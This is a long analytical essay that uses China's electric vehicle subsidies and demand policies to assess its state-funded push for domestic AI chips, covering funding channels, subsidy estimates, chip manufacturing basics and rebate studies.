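# What China's electric vehicle subsidies predict about its state-backed AI chip push

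## The two industries and how the Chinese state supports them

Industrial policy is the use of state power to change what a country's firms produce, and China practises it across most of its manufacturing. Over about fifteen years, and at a cost of $231 billion by one estimate, its central and local governments built up an electric vehicle industry that is now the largest in the world. They are also trying to build a supply of AI chips (the processors that train and run AI models) that does not depend on American technology. Many of the same ministries, funds and local officials work on both industries, with many of the same tools. This makes the car industry an obvious precedent for forecasting how much computing capacity China will have in five or ten years. Whether it is a good precedent depends partly on how different the two products are to make.

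### How an electric car and an AI chip come to exist

An electric car replaces the engine, gearbox and exhaust with a battery, one or more motors, and electronics that convert the battery's current into the form the motors need. The battery is the expensive part. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) puts it at roughly 30% of the vehicle's cost. A battery maker coats thin metal foils with chemical pastes, winds or stacks the foils with a separator between them, adds a liquid electrolyte, seals the cell and charges it for the first time. Many cells together make a pack. The carmaker presses and welds a body, paints it, and fits the pack, the motor and the interior.

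All of this is hard to do cheaply, but a determined firm can buy the equipment. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Chan, 2025) describes how Tesla worked with the Chinese machinery maker LK Group and its Italian subsidiary on a huge press that casts large aluminium car parts. Chinese carmakers soon installed similar presses, some of them from LK Group.

Engineers at firms such as Nvidia and HiSilicon, the design arm of the Chinese electronics group Huawei, use specialised software to lay out the tens of billions of transistors in an AI chip. They then send the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC in Taiwan is the world's leading foundry, and SMIC is the largest in China.

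The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and builds the circuit on it in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, and then etches away or adds material according to the pattern. The projection step is called lithography, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The better deep ultraviolet machines use light of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. A foundry without EUV can split a fine pattern over several exposures, but this adds steps and chances for error. Foundries label each manufacturing generation, or process node, in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The label no longer measures any particular feature, but a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. Schindowski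 and colleagues write that nobody can currently make processors below 5 nm without EUV machines, which export controls led by the United States keep out of China.

Some chips on every wafer fail. The share that work is the yield, and with big chips it dominates the cost. In the simplest model defects fall at random, and a chip works only if none lands on it, which gives

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres, and about 65 of them fit on a wafer. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% work, or 29 chips. With 0.2 defects the yield drops to 20%, or 13 chips. The wafer costs the same to process either way, so doubling the defects more than doubles the cost of a working chip. Designers soften this by including spare circuits and switching off the broken ones.

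An AI processor does arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips with wiring that runs vertically through the silicon. In advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a densely wired base. Server makers put several of these packages into one machine with networking, power and cooling, and a data centre links thousands of these machines. A shortage at any stage limits total output, so a foundry with plenty of good processors but no HBM has nothing to sell to an AI company.

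### Who acts in Chinese industrial policy

The State Council, China's cabinet, heads the government and issues the national plans, the best known of which are the five-year plans. These set priorities and some targets, but much of their effect comes from indicating where money and political favour will go. Chan describes the central government using such documents to signal to local governments and firms where to direct their resources. The Communist Party sits above the State Council and has taken over more of the policymaking under Xi Jinping. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, traces how reforms in 2018 and 2023 moved authority from ministries to Party commissions.

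Two central agencies do most of the detailed industrial planning. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), created in 2003, plans for the whole economy and employs mostly economists. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), created in 2008, employs more engineers and plans sector by sector. It drafted Made in China 2025, the 2015 blueprint for advanced manufacturing, and supervises the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the central government's equity fund for chips, known as the Big Fund. The two agencies compete for influence. The Ministry of Finance pays out central subsidies and helps set tax policy. In October 2026, it and the tax administration announced that the value-added tax rebate on exported electric vehicles would fall from 13% to 9% the following April, according to Xinhua's *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market*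 (2026).

Local governments turn the plans into factories. The state owns all land in China, and provinces and cities decide which firms get it, on what terms, and what loans, tax breaks and investment come with it. Local leaders' promotions have long depended on local growth. Schindowski and colleagues add that promotion also depends on following central priorities, and that officials need to protect local jobs and social stability. A new car plant or chip factory helps with all of these goals, even if the next province is building one too. DiPippo and colleagues argue that this system has led to rapid expansion, but also to duplication and local protectionism.

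State-owned banks supply most of the outside finance, and government funds buy shares in favoured companies. Firms compete for this help in what Schindowski and colleagues call a tournament-like system. Winners, many of them private, gain access to several state-controlled resources at once. DiPippo and colleagues write that Beijing prefers state-owned enterprises for upstream, capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries, and leaves fast-moving ones, including electric vehicles and AI, to private firms under political supervision. AI chips fit both descriptions, which may help explain their unusual current arrangement, in which a vice premier and the NDRC are in charge and a private company, Huawei, organises the work.

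### Vehicles, 2001 to 2023

China's electric car policy grew out of its failure to catch up in petrol cars. From 1984, foreign carmakers entered the country through joint ventures with Chinese partners, more than 70 of them by 2000, in the hope that Chinese firms would gain technology in return for market access. Volkswagen and General Motors made billions, but Chinese firms never learned to build a world-class petrol engine. The joint ventures did leave behind a large base of parts suppliers. China was stronger in batteries. BYD and ATL, the company from which the battery maker CATL later emerged, were already making them for phones and music players, and by 2010 China accounted for about a third of world exports of lithium-ion batteries.

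In 2001 the Ministry of Science and Technology opened an electric vehicle project under the 863 programme, a national scheme for high-technology research. The project was justified mainly by China's dependence on imported oil. The idea of leapfrogging foreign carmakers gained support after 2007, when Wan Gang, a former Audi engineer, became science minister. In 2009 a pilot scheme set ten cities targets for electrifying buses and taxis, and none met them. Trials of purchase subsidies followed in several large cities, and in 2013 the government turned them into a national rebate. It paid the rebate to manufacturers, who were meant to pass it on to buyers as lower prices.

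Some manufacturers cheated, and from 2016 the government relied more on other tools. It built charging stations ahead of demand, exempted electric cars from big cities' limits on licence plates, and introduced the dual-credit system, which requires carmakers to earn or buy credits for a set share of new energy vehicles. In 2018 Shanghai signed a factory agreement with Tesla, with cheap land and favourable loans. Officials hoped a strong foreign competitor would force Chinese firms to improve. The national rebate expired at the end of 2022, but electric cars stayed fully exempt from purchase tax until the end of 2025. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Global EV sales reach 20.7 million units in 2025, growing by 20%* describes a half exemption and a revised trade-in subsidy for 2026.

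### Chips, from the 1990s to the current plan

China's chip effort is older than its electric car effort. In the 1990s the government tried to set up modern production lines with the state-owned manufacturer Huahong, which had a joint venture with Japan's NEC. The attempt failed, which Schindowski and colleagues attribute to bureaucratic hurdles and to weak Chinese design firms that gave the lines too little to make. SMIC followed in 2000 under Richard Chang, a Taiwanese-American who had worked at Texas Instruments and TSMC. It later paid TSMC $375 million in a dispute over alleged theft of intellectual property. Huawei set up HiSilicon in 2004. The government had offered foreign carmakers access to the Chinese market in exchange for technology, but it could not do the same with foreign chip companies, because they made chips in China but sold most of them elsewhere.

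The Big Fund opened in 2014 with a target of $21.8 billion. Its first phase went mainly into expanding foundries and starting a memory chip industry. AMEC and Naura, two Chinese makers of chip manufacturing equipment, received only about 2% between them, so the expansion still depended on foreign machines. Relying on those machines looked reasonable until the United States sanctioned the telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei between 2017 and 2019. The fund's second phase, which began in 2019, focused more on domestic supply chains. In October 2022, the United States imposed export controls that restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The fund's third phase followed in 2024.

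After the controls, and after corruption cases that reached the top of the Big Fund, the leadership moved to the Huawei-centred arrangement. It is hard to establish how this arrangement works in practice. Schindowski and colleagues warn that evidence for the years since 2022 is limited because Beijing has become careful about what it publishes on chips. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, clearly makes chips a priority. It promises "extraordinary measures" on core technologies including integrated circuits, and DiPippo and colleagues count integrated circuits among its ten new priority industries.

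### What the vehicle policy produced

China officially groups battery-electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles as new energy vehicles (NEVs). The standard sales figures come from the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers (CAAM). Its annual series, reproduced in chinadata.live's *China NEV Sales (New Energy Vehicles)*, rises from 8,000 vehicles in 2011 to 331,000 in 2015 and 1.26 million in 2018. Sales then stalled at 1.21 million in 2019 and 1.37 million in 2020, about 5% of all vehicle sales based on the market totals in *A Glance at the Chinese NEV Deployment in 2021* (Wang, 2021). At that point, almost twenty years after the first research programme, an observer could fairly have called the policy an expensive disappointment. Sales then rose to 3.5 million in 2021 and 6.9 million in 2022.

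| Period | NEVs sold (millions) | Sold in China | Exported | NEV share of all vehicle sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 31.6% |
| 2024 | 12.9 | 11.6 | 1.3 | 40.9% |
| 2025 | 16.5 | 13.9 | 2.6 | 47.9% |
| January–October 2026 | 14.4 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 54.8% |

These figures all come from CAAM. Gasgoo's *China's annual auto output, sales both hit record high in 2024* gives the 2024 figures and the growth rates used to calculate those for 2023. The 2025 figures are from *China's 2025 auto market hits new highs in both annual sales, output*, by Monika, and the 2026 total is from *10月新能源汽车月度新车销量占比达64.3%*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report by 唐 (2026). CAAM's totals include exports, so they are easy to confuse with domestic sales. Schindowski and colleagues, for example, give 13.88 million as the sales figure for 2024, but that is CAAM's count of sales within China in 2025.

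The split between domestic sales and exports matters most in 2026, when exports accounted for all of the growth in NEV sales over the first ten months. Total sales were 11.3% higher than a year earlier, while exports rose 130%. These rates imply that sales inside China fell from about 10.9 million to 9.8 million. NEVs' share of the market kept rising because petrol car sales fell faster. Yicai Global's *China's Car Sales Fall for 13th Straight Month in October* (2026) gives retail figures from a separate body, the China Passenger Car Association. In October, NEV sales were down 14% from a year earlier and petrol car sales were down 45%, which left NEVs with a record 67.5% of a much smaller market.

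Chinese brands took 69.5% of all passenger vehicle sales in 2025, including petrol cars and exports, in a market that foreign brands once dominated. Of that year's NEVs, 10.6 million were fully battery-powered and 5.9 million were plug-in hybrids, according to the trade publication Just Auto. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 21 million electric car sales worldwide in 2025, a quarter of all cars sold. CAAM counted 13 million passenger NEVs sold within China.

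How much the export boom still depends on state support is debatable. Cui Dongshu, head of the passenger car association's secretariat, told Chinese media that supply chains and technology sustain it, rather than tax incentives. The cut in the export rebate in April 2027 will partly test that claim, since it will hit cheap models with thin margins hardest.

### Three meanings of success

People who say that China "succeeded" in electric vehicles, or will succeed in chips, may mean any of three things. *Domestic supply* means that Chinese firms can meet China's demand using inputs that no foreign government can cut off. *Competitive cost* means that buyers who are free to choose a foreign product buy the Chinese one at a price that covers its costs. *Technical leadership* means that the Chinese product equals or beats the best available anywhere.

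Electric vehicles score well on cost, technological leadership and domestic supply, with some doubt about cost while subsidies and price wars continue. In *The Power of Innovation*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kennedy (2026) calls them a "disruptive success" and judges China to be well ahead of other countries in both the cars and their batteries. He calls advanced semiconductors a "disruptive failure", an industry in which Chinese policy may distort the world market without achieving much. Kennedy's definition of technological leadership includes mass production and the spread of a technology to its users, but for chips it helps to consider these separately. A Chinese AI chip that costs twice as much as Nvidia's and runs at half the speed fails on cost and leadership. It can still add to domestic supply, and Chinese AI companies will buy it if Nvidia's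 chip is not for sale in China.

DiPippo and colleagues provide some evidence about which of these Beijing cares about most. They took thirteen goals of industrial policy, chose official phrases for each, and measured how much more often the phrases appeared in Chinese academic journals in 2025 than in 2015. Self-reliance rose the most, followed by technology leadership, while global competitiveness ranked twelfth. The method measures trends in academic writing rather than government spending, and phrases that were already common in 2015 had less room to rise. But the ranking matches the language of the new five-year plan. If it is even roughly right, the government may keep paying for chips that would lose badly in an open market, as long as they come from Chinese factories.

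## How much money went in, and through which channels

China publishes neither a budget broken down by industry nor the value of the subsidies it is supposed to report to the World Trade Organization, as DiPippo and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore add up what they can see or infer, and their totals depend heavily on what they count. One estimate put economy-wide industrial policy spending at 1.7% of GDP in 2019. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for 2023 was higher, at about 4%, mainly because it put a value on cheap loans and land. Totals for vehicles and chips have the same problem.

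### The $231 billion estimate for vehicles

The best-known total comes from *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), published by CSIS, the Washington research centre that also published Kennedy's report. The paper puts government support for electric vehicles from 2009 to 2023 at $230.9 billion, in five categories: rebates to buyers, exemption from the 10% purchase tax, money for charging stations and other infrastructure, research programmes, and government purchases of electric vehicles. The rebates and the tax exemption account for the vast majority.

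Few of these sums come straight from government accounts. CSIS assumed that a quarter of the vehicles sold did not qualify for the rebate, and that local governments added 15% to what the central government paid. It also assumed that 90% of the car industry's government-funded research and half of the government's vehicle purchases went to new energy vehicles. To estimate the tax exemption, it used average prices of 250,000 yuan for passenger cars and 1.2 million yuan for commercial vehicles. The passenger car price strongly affects the estimate because the exemption is a percentage of it.

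Support averaged about $6.7 billion a year from 2009 to 2017, or $61 billion in all. It roughly tripled in 2018–2020, and 2022 and 2023 together cost $91 billion, about 40% of the fifteen-year total. Much of the support came after sales had taken off, because a tax exemption costs more when more people buy cars. Support shrank relative to the size of the industry, from 42.4% of the value of electric vehicle sales in 2009–2017 to 11.4% in 2023. Support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to $4,764 in 2023. The $231 billion total overstates the cost of creating the industry, since it includes a lot of money that went to buyers of an established product.

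The size of the tax exemption is in dispute. China's tax authority reported that it exempted buyers from 121.8 billion yuan ($17.2 billion) of purchase tax in 2023, less than half of what CSIS calculated. Putting the official number into CSIS's own framework halves the result for that year:

| 2023 | CSIS's own estimate | With the tax authority's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase tax exemption | $39.6 billion | $17.2 billion |
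| Other four categories | $5.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Total | $45.3 billion | $22.9 billion |
| Share of the value of sales | 11.4% | 5.8% |
| Per vehicle | $4,764 | about $2,400 |

The price assumption probably explains much of the gap. Buyers in China took about 8.3 million new energy vehicles in 2023, so the official figure comes to 14,700 yuan per vehicle. At a 10% tax rate, that implies an average taxable price of 147,000 yuan, which is far below the assumed 250,000 and more plausible for a market with so many small, cheap models. CSIS's per-vehicle figure also implies that it divided by about 9.5 million vehicles. That is the industry association's total, which includes 1.2 million exports that aren't subject to Chinese purchase tax.

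CSIS kept its own estimate because it wanted a consistent series over time, and the tax authority had not explained its assumptions or published figures for earlier years. That choice is reasonable for studying trends but poor for judging the level of support in 2023. Using the official figure for 2022 lowers that year's total from $45.8 billion to $28.6 billion. Correcting only 2022 and 2023 lowers the fifteen-year total to about $191 billion.

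### What the estimate leaves out

Other omissions make CSIS's total too low. It left out small local rebate programmes, cheap land, electricity and credit, local governments' investments in carmakers, and subsidies to battery makers and the rest of the supply chain. CSIS thought these could together be about as large as the amount it counted. The car industry as a whole borrowed at about 2% in 2022, half the average rate for business loans. The city of Hefei invested 5 billion yuan in the carmaker NIO in 2020 for 17% of its core business, and sold most of the stake in 2022. CATL, the largest battery maker, reported $77 million of government subsidies in 2018 and $809 million in 2023.

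*Global Clean Investment Monitor* (Deese, Sidner and colleagues, 2025) also estimated support for the industry, counting grants, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap equity for vehicles and batteries from 2018 to 2024. It found $72.8 billion of support for manufacturing, or 46% of the total, which implies a total of about $158 billion. CSIS's figures imply about $170 billion for only the six years to 2023, although CSIS did not count batteries, loans or equity. One likely reason for the difference is that Deese and colleagues took the value of purchase incentives from government reports. They also left out research spending.

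The equity subsidy is estimated as the amount by which firms with large state shareholders earn less than similar companies worldwide. This captures real help that other methods miss, but it should be treated with some caution. Several of these firms are old state carmakers whose petrol business is collapsing, and the method cannot distinguish a bad investment that the state has failed to abandon from a deliberate subsidy to electric cars.

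The two estimates agree that purchase incentives fell. Deese and colleagues put them at $9,800 per vehicle in 2018 and $1,500 in 2024, when European buyers received an average of $6,500 and American buyers $6,400. Support for manufacturing rose from just over $5 billion a year to $17.5 billion. Private investment in new factories fell sharply in 2023 and 2024 while manufacturing subsidies kept rising, so the state was spending more on an industry that already had too many factories.

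### The Big Fund and the other chip money

The most visible channel for chips is the Big Fund, which has raised money three times. According to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, it raised 138.7 billion yuan ($21.8 billion) in 2014, 204 billion ($29 billion) in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The total is 687 billion yuan, or about $98 billion. The main backers were the Ministry of Finance and the China Development Bank, a state-owned policy bank. The fund buys shares in chip companies and can sell them later, so some of its investments may return more than they cost. DiPippo and colleagues cite a reported return of 125% on the first round between 2014 and 2019.

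This figure is often confused with a much larger one, a semiconductor industry estimate of $142 billion for all Chinese government incentives for chips from 2014 to 2023. Kennedy attributes that sum to the Big Fund, but the fund's two rounds raised by the end of 2023 total only about $51 billion. If the industry estimate is sound, at least $90 billion came through other channels, and chips received about $14 billion a year, close to the $15 billion a year that CSIS counts for electric vehicles. The two estimates differ too much in what they cover for an exact comparison, but a large difference in spending is unlikely to explain why China leads in electric vehicles and trails in chips.

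Local governments supply part of the rest through guidance funds. A government puts in the first money, sets the priorities and hires professional managers, who bring in other investors. China had fewer than 100 of these funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 by 2024. Their headline totals are unreliable. Wang gives 7.7 trillion yuan of committed capital by the end of 2024, while DiPippo and colleagues give more than 13 trillion by 2025, about half of it invested. A study they cite of 1,849 funds found that by 2021 only 26% had reached their target size, and only about a third had made even one investment. Nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital between 2000 and 2023 went to firms related to AI, a category that includes far more than chips.

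Since January 2025 the central government has added two funds for young companies: a 60 billion yuan fund for the AI supply chain and a 100 billion yuan venture capital fund that also covers quantum technology and medicine.

Tax relief and bank credit are harder to measure. Chip companies get a corporate income tax holiday of several years, and those that qualify as high-technology enterprises pay 15% instead of 25%. Neither break helps a company that makes no profit, so unlike the Big Fund's support, they reward firms that are already selling something. To measure support through credit, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compared the interest that companies pay with market rates. In 2023 the Chinese firms in its sample, drawn from many industries, saved more than 2% of their revenue by borrowing below market rates, a higher ratio than in any other region surveyed.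 Below-market borrowing was by far the largest kind of support the OECD measured in China, and both vehicle estimates show how easily a total can omit or misjudge it.

### The data centre plan

The newest planned funding is for data centres. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the planning agency NDRC was drafting a plan to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years in a national network of them. According to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*, which summarises the report, state-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres. Ultra-long-term government bonds and state investment funds would supply most of the money, and bank loans and private capital would supply the rest. The total excludes separate spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

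Officials have since confirmed the network, but describe the funding differently. Computing is one of the "Six Networks", an infrastructure programme that also covers water, power grids, telecoms, underground pipes and logistics. A top-level decision formalised the programme in April. On 18 June an NDRC spokesperson said market forces would play the decisive role in building the computing network, as Zhang (2026) reported for China Daily. According to the Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026), government bonds and policy banks pay mainly for projects such as flood defences, while power, computing and telecoms are expected to rely on corporate investment.

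On 31 July the NDRC gave a bigger number, an expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that most of it depends on enterprises. 刘's *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026), a Chinese account of the same briefing, attributes the number to calculations by "relevant institutions". The number is therefore a forecast of total investment rather than a state budget. The NDRC also warned against a headlong rush into computing projects, according to 证券时报's *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026).

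Caixin's *China's Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026) reports that four weeks later the commission was still working out how to finance the six networks. In September the industry ministry published its own five-year plan, with 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure by 2030. This overlaps with the NDRC's figure, so adding the two would double-count some of the money. The plan's target for AI computing capacity is 9,800 exaflops (one exaflop is a quintillion operations per second), according to EHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). The country had 2,185 in June, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

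By early December 2026 the computing network was official policy, but the 2 trillion yuan of mostly state money was still known only from a press report about a draft. The state has clearly made private projects easier to finance. 央视新闻's *“六张网”背后的资金密码* (2026), a state television report, covers Huailai, a county in Hebei province where 33 companies have signed up for computing projects worth more than 200 billion yuan, over 80% of it private. Since September, policy banks have been able to put money into such projects that counts towards the company's own capital, which makes it easier to borrow the rest. One operator there received 113 million yuan, and it estimates that the infrastructure alone for a 50-megawatt data centre costs 500 million yuan.

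### Paying per car and paying in advance

Counting only the totals hides a difference in how the two industries get their money. A rebate or a tax exemption costs the state

cost = payment per vehicle × vehicles sold

Under such a scheme, if a carmaker builds a factory and nobody wants the cars, the state owes nothing, and the owners and lenders take the loss. If the cars sell better than expected, the state pays more, as happened in 2022 and 2023. Officials do not have to predict which company will make good cars, because buyers decide where the money goes. But the subsidy rewards volume, and a mediocre car that qualifies earns the same subsidy as a good one.

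With equity, the state pays before anyone knows whether the factory will work. How much of that is really a subsidy becomes clear only later, and depends on the return that the state gives up:

annual subsidy = capital invested × (normal return − actual return)

If investors would normally expect 8% a year and the Big Fund's third round of 344 billion yuan earns 3%, the subsidy is about 17 billion yuan ($2.4 billion) a year. If the companies collapse, the fund could lose all 344 billion. If they do as well as the first round reportedly did, there is no subsidy and the state makes money. The Big Fund's $98 billion is therefore not directly comparable with CSIS's $231 billion, because the money for car buyers is gone, while an unknown part of the chip money will come back.

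Loans work in a similar way. The subsidy is the interest the borrower saves, plus any principal it fails to repay. State-owned banks can absorb many such losses because the state backs them. In 2025 it issued 500 billion yuan of special bonds to strengthen the capital of the largest ones, according to the NDRC (2026).

Estimates differ on how much of China's electric vehicle support depended on sales. CSIS counts nearly all of it as following the sale of a car. Deese and colleagues, who include batteries and equity, put purchase incentives at 60% of support in 2018 and 49% in 2024. Some of the remaining support also depended on success, since CATL's reduced tax rate was worth more as its profits grew. But payments for each unit sold were central to the policy while the industry was developing, and AI chips have no sales-based support of comparable weight.

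Foundries need money long before they can sell working chips. NIO could start by paying an established carmaker, JAC, to build its cars, and prove that people wanted them before it took over the plant. A chip designer can also hire a manufacturer, but somebody has to build the foundry, fill it with expensive machines and run it through a long period when most of the chips fail. A subsidy for each working chip would not get the foundry built unless investors already believed it would succeed. The drawback of paying up front is that officials and fund managers have to choose companies before there is much evidence, and a company can do well by impressing them instead of its customers.

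Guidance funds often fail to provide the patient investment they were set up to offer. Hard technology companies may need 12 to 15 years, according to DiPippo and colleagues, while a typical fund lasts six or seven. Investment contracts also shift losses onto the companies. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals include a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a date for its stock market listing. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable, and founders who cannot pay may end up on a national blacklist of debtors. These terms make the investment more like a loan. They protect public money, but they give founders strong reasons to avoid a difficult ten-year project in chipmaking equipment and choose work that will show results in three years.

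Spending on data centres is a partial exception. Operators pay for chips when they receive them, so if they have to buy mostly domestic chips, as the draft plan reportedly requires, Huawei and its rivals will earn more of their money from sales. That would make chip policy more like vehicle policy, except that the buyers would be a few state-owned companies and large private groups instead of millions of drivers.

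### Against private spending in the United States

The Big Fund is large for a government programme. Its third round alone roughly matches the $52.7 billion American chip subsidy law, as Wang notes. But it is small compared with what American technology companies spend. Meta, Microsoft and their peers plan about $725 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to The Decoder, and at that rate they would spend as much as all three Big Fund rounds in about seven weeks. The reported Chinese data centre plan comes to $59 billion a year, a twelfth of the American figure. The NDRC's wider forecast, which includes private investment, comes to $118 billion a year, or a sixth. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) gives a less certain figure for all Chinese AI investment in 2026, which is about a fifth of the American one.

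Lower labour and construction costs mean that a dollar builds more data centre in China, so the real gap in buildings and power supply is narrower than these ratios suggest. The ratios also compare different kinds of spending, since the Big Fund pays for chip factories while most of the American money goes into using chips. Still, they show that Chinese chip policy faces a kind of competition that vehicle policy did not. When China was subsidising its first electric cars, the foreign carmakers that might have stayed ahead were slow to invest in them, and CSIS faulted Western companies and governments for dithering as late as 2024. By contrast, orders from Nvidia's customers are paying for its next designs and for TSMC's next factories, with shareholders and lenders bearing the risk. This makes it much harder for China to buy technical leadership in chips than it was in cars. The competition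 matters less for domestic supply, since export controls keep Nvidia's best chips off the Chinese market.

### Whether strained budgets limit the chip push

Public money is tighter than it was when the vehicle industry took off. Government revenue has been flat since 2020, and the combined deficit reached 9% of GDP in 2025. Local governments have suffered most, because they used to raise much of their income by selling land to property developers, and that market collapsed. DiPippo and colleagues found that the total cash subsidies reported by companies listed on China's stock markets peaked at about 240 billion yuan in 2022 and fell to 182 billion in 2025. Industrial and information technology companies took the largest cuts in 2024. The value of tax breaks to listed companies also fell, from 367 billion yuan to 308 billion. In March 2026 the central government announced a list of subsidies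 that local governments may no longer offer.

The central government, by contrast, issued 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long-term special bonds in 2025, according to the NDRC. That is several times the size of the Big Fund's third round, and more than three times the roughly 400 billion yuan a year that the draft data centre plan would need from all sources. But the bonds also fund other programmes. The trade-in scheme for cars, appliances and electronics took 300 billion yuan in 2025, and the government has cut it to 250 billion for 2026. Competition for this money may help explain why officials now stress corporate investment in computing.

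Tight budgets are therefore unlikely to stop the projects that Beijing cares about most, such as leading foundries and Huawei's suppliers. They are more likely to reduce funding for lower-priority projects. Guidance funds depended heavily on land revenue, many local governments promised capital that they could not deliver, and by 2023 fewer than a third of the funds had reached their fundraising targets. Some of this shortfall does no harm, because cities were competing to pay for the same kinds of chip factory. But some of the strongest vehicle companies grew out of local investments that no ministry had planned, and a city that wanted to back the chip equivalent of NIO today would find it harder to raise the money.

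## How the state created buyers

A subsidy for each car sold only works if people want the cars, and in 2009 very few did. Electric cars cost far more than petrol cars, had a short range and were hard to charge. Over the next decade, Chinese governments bought some of the cars themselves, paid households to buy others, made petrol cars harder to own, built chargers, and finally made carmakers responsible for finding customers. Beijing now wants data centres to buy Chinese AI chips and is using some similar tools, but these buyers are companies whose products suffer if the chips are bad.

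### A pilot programme that missed its targets

The "ten cities, thousand vehicles" programme of 2009 asked each participating city to put 1,000 electric or hybrid vehicles on the road. It started with public fleets, which local officials could order directly. Four ministries ran the programme, expanded it to 25 cities and projected total sales of 53,000 vehicles by 2012. Actual sales reached 27,432, of which private owners bought only 4,400, according to China Daily's *Subsidies for green cars not bringing expected results*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Round Two Electric Cars* reports that only seven of the 25 cities had reached 1,000 vehicles by the end of 2012.

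Subsidies alone did not get households to buy electric cars. From 2010 a private buyer could get 3,000 yuan for each kilowatt-hour of battery capacity, up to 60,000 yuan for a fully electric car. Cities added their own subsidies but often reserved them for locally built models. BYD had more than 800 E6 taxis on the road in Shenzhen, its home city, but could hardly sell the model anywhere else.

The programme still had lasting effects. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, argues in *Assessment of Electric Car Promotion Policies in Chinese Cities* (2018) that the pilot and its later expansions shaped where electric cars spread. Fleets of electric taxis and buses also gave companies a reason to build charging stations before many people owned electric cars.

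### Rebates that became harder to earn

The national rebate of 2013 depended on range. A fully electric car had to travel at least 80 kilometres on a charge, and earned between 35,000 and 60,000 yuan depending on how far it could go. The government then raised the minimum range to 100 kilometres in 2016 and 150 in 2018, when the battery also had to store at least 105 watt-hours per kilogram. Cars with denser batteries or better efficiency earned more. In 2019 the minimum rose to 250 kilometres, and the rebate was only 18,000 yuan, or 25,000 for cars that could travel more than 400. A car that earned a rebate in 2014 could easily have earned nothing five years later, so carmakers had to keep improving their cars to qualify.

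Zhang, Burke and Wang (2024) point out that list prices might have been lower without the rebate, so buyers and sellers probably shared the benefit.

The exemption from the 10% purchase tax ran alongside the rebate and outlasted it. The exemption was worth more on expensive cars, whatever their range. Its effect on sales is hard to isolate because it applied in every city at once, so researchers have no cities without the exemption to use for comparison.

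### How many sales the rebates caused

*The Role of Government in the Market for Electric Vehicles* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence on the rebates. It uses quarterly sales of each version of each model in 150 cities from 2015 to 2018. Comparing subsidies with sales would be misleading, because a city may subsidise electric cars more when they are selling badly. Expensive cars may also be better in ways the data do not record, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

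To deal with the first problem, the researchers compared neighbouring cities, where buyers should have similar tastes and face similar economic conditions but local policies can differ sharply. For the second, they used the range thresholds in the central rebate. A car just above a threshold gets a much larger rebate than a nearly identical car just below it, so differences in sales around the thresholds show how buyers respond to price. The researchers also used battery capacity, which affects a car's cost, for the same purpose. These corrections more than doubled the estimated effect of price.

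One study found that a rebate of 10,000 yuan raised electric car sales by about 16%. Central and local rebates together averaged 44,400 yuan per car, or 26% of the list price, and the study attributes about 55% of private sales to them. Governments spent 55 billion yuan on rebates that produced about 561,000 extra sales, or 98,000 yuan per extra sale. This is more than twice the average rebate because governments also paid people who would have bought an electric car anyway.

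The 55% is probably somewhat too high. The calculation assumes that list prices would have stayed the same without the rebates, though carmakers might have cut some. It also excludes institutional buyers, who made up about 35% of the market. But it leaves out any effect that higher sales had on battery costs in later years, which could be large. Events in 2019 suggest that demand depended heavily on the rebates. The government cut the central payment by more than half and told local governments to stop theirs, and sales then stayed below the previous year's level for six months. In April 2020 the government extended the rebate until 2022, with further cuts each year.

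### Number plates and chargers

Beijing, Shanghai and several other large cities ration number plates for petrol cars by lottery or auction. Electric cars are exempt or get priority, so a household that keeps losing the lottery can buy an electric car instead.

The effect of this privilege is still poorly measured. Li, Pham and colleagues write in *The rise of electric vehicles in China* that plate and driving exemptions have had limited effects because people adapt. But the finding in the 2020 study concerns exemptions from driving bans, which apply only at peak hours in city centres. Drivers can avoid such a ban by travelling at another time or taking the train, but people without a plate cannot use a car at all. The weak result for driving bans is therefore little evidence about the effect of plate quotas.

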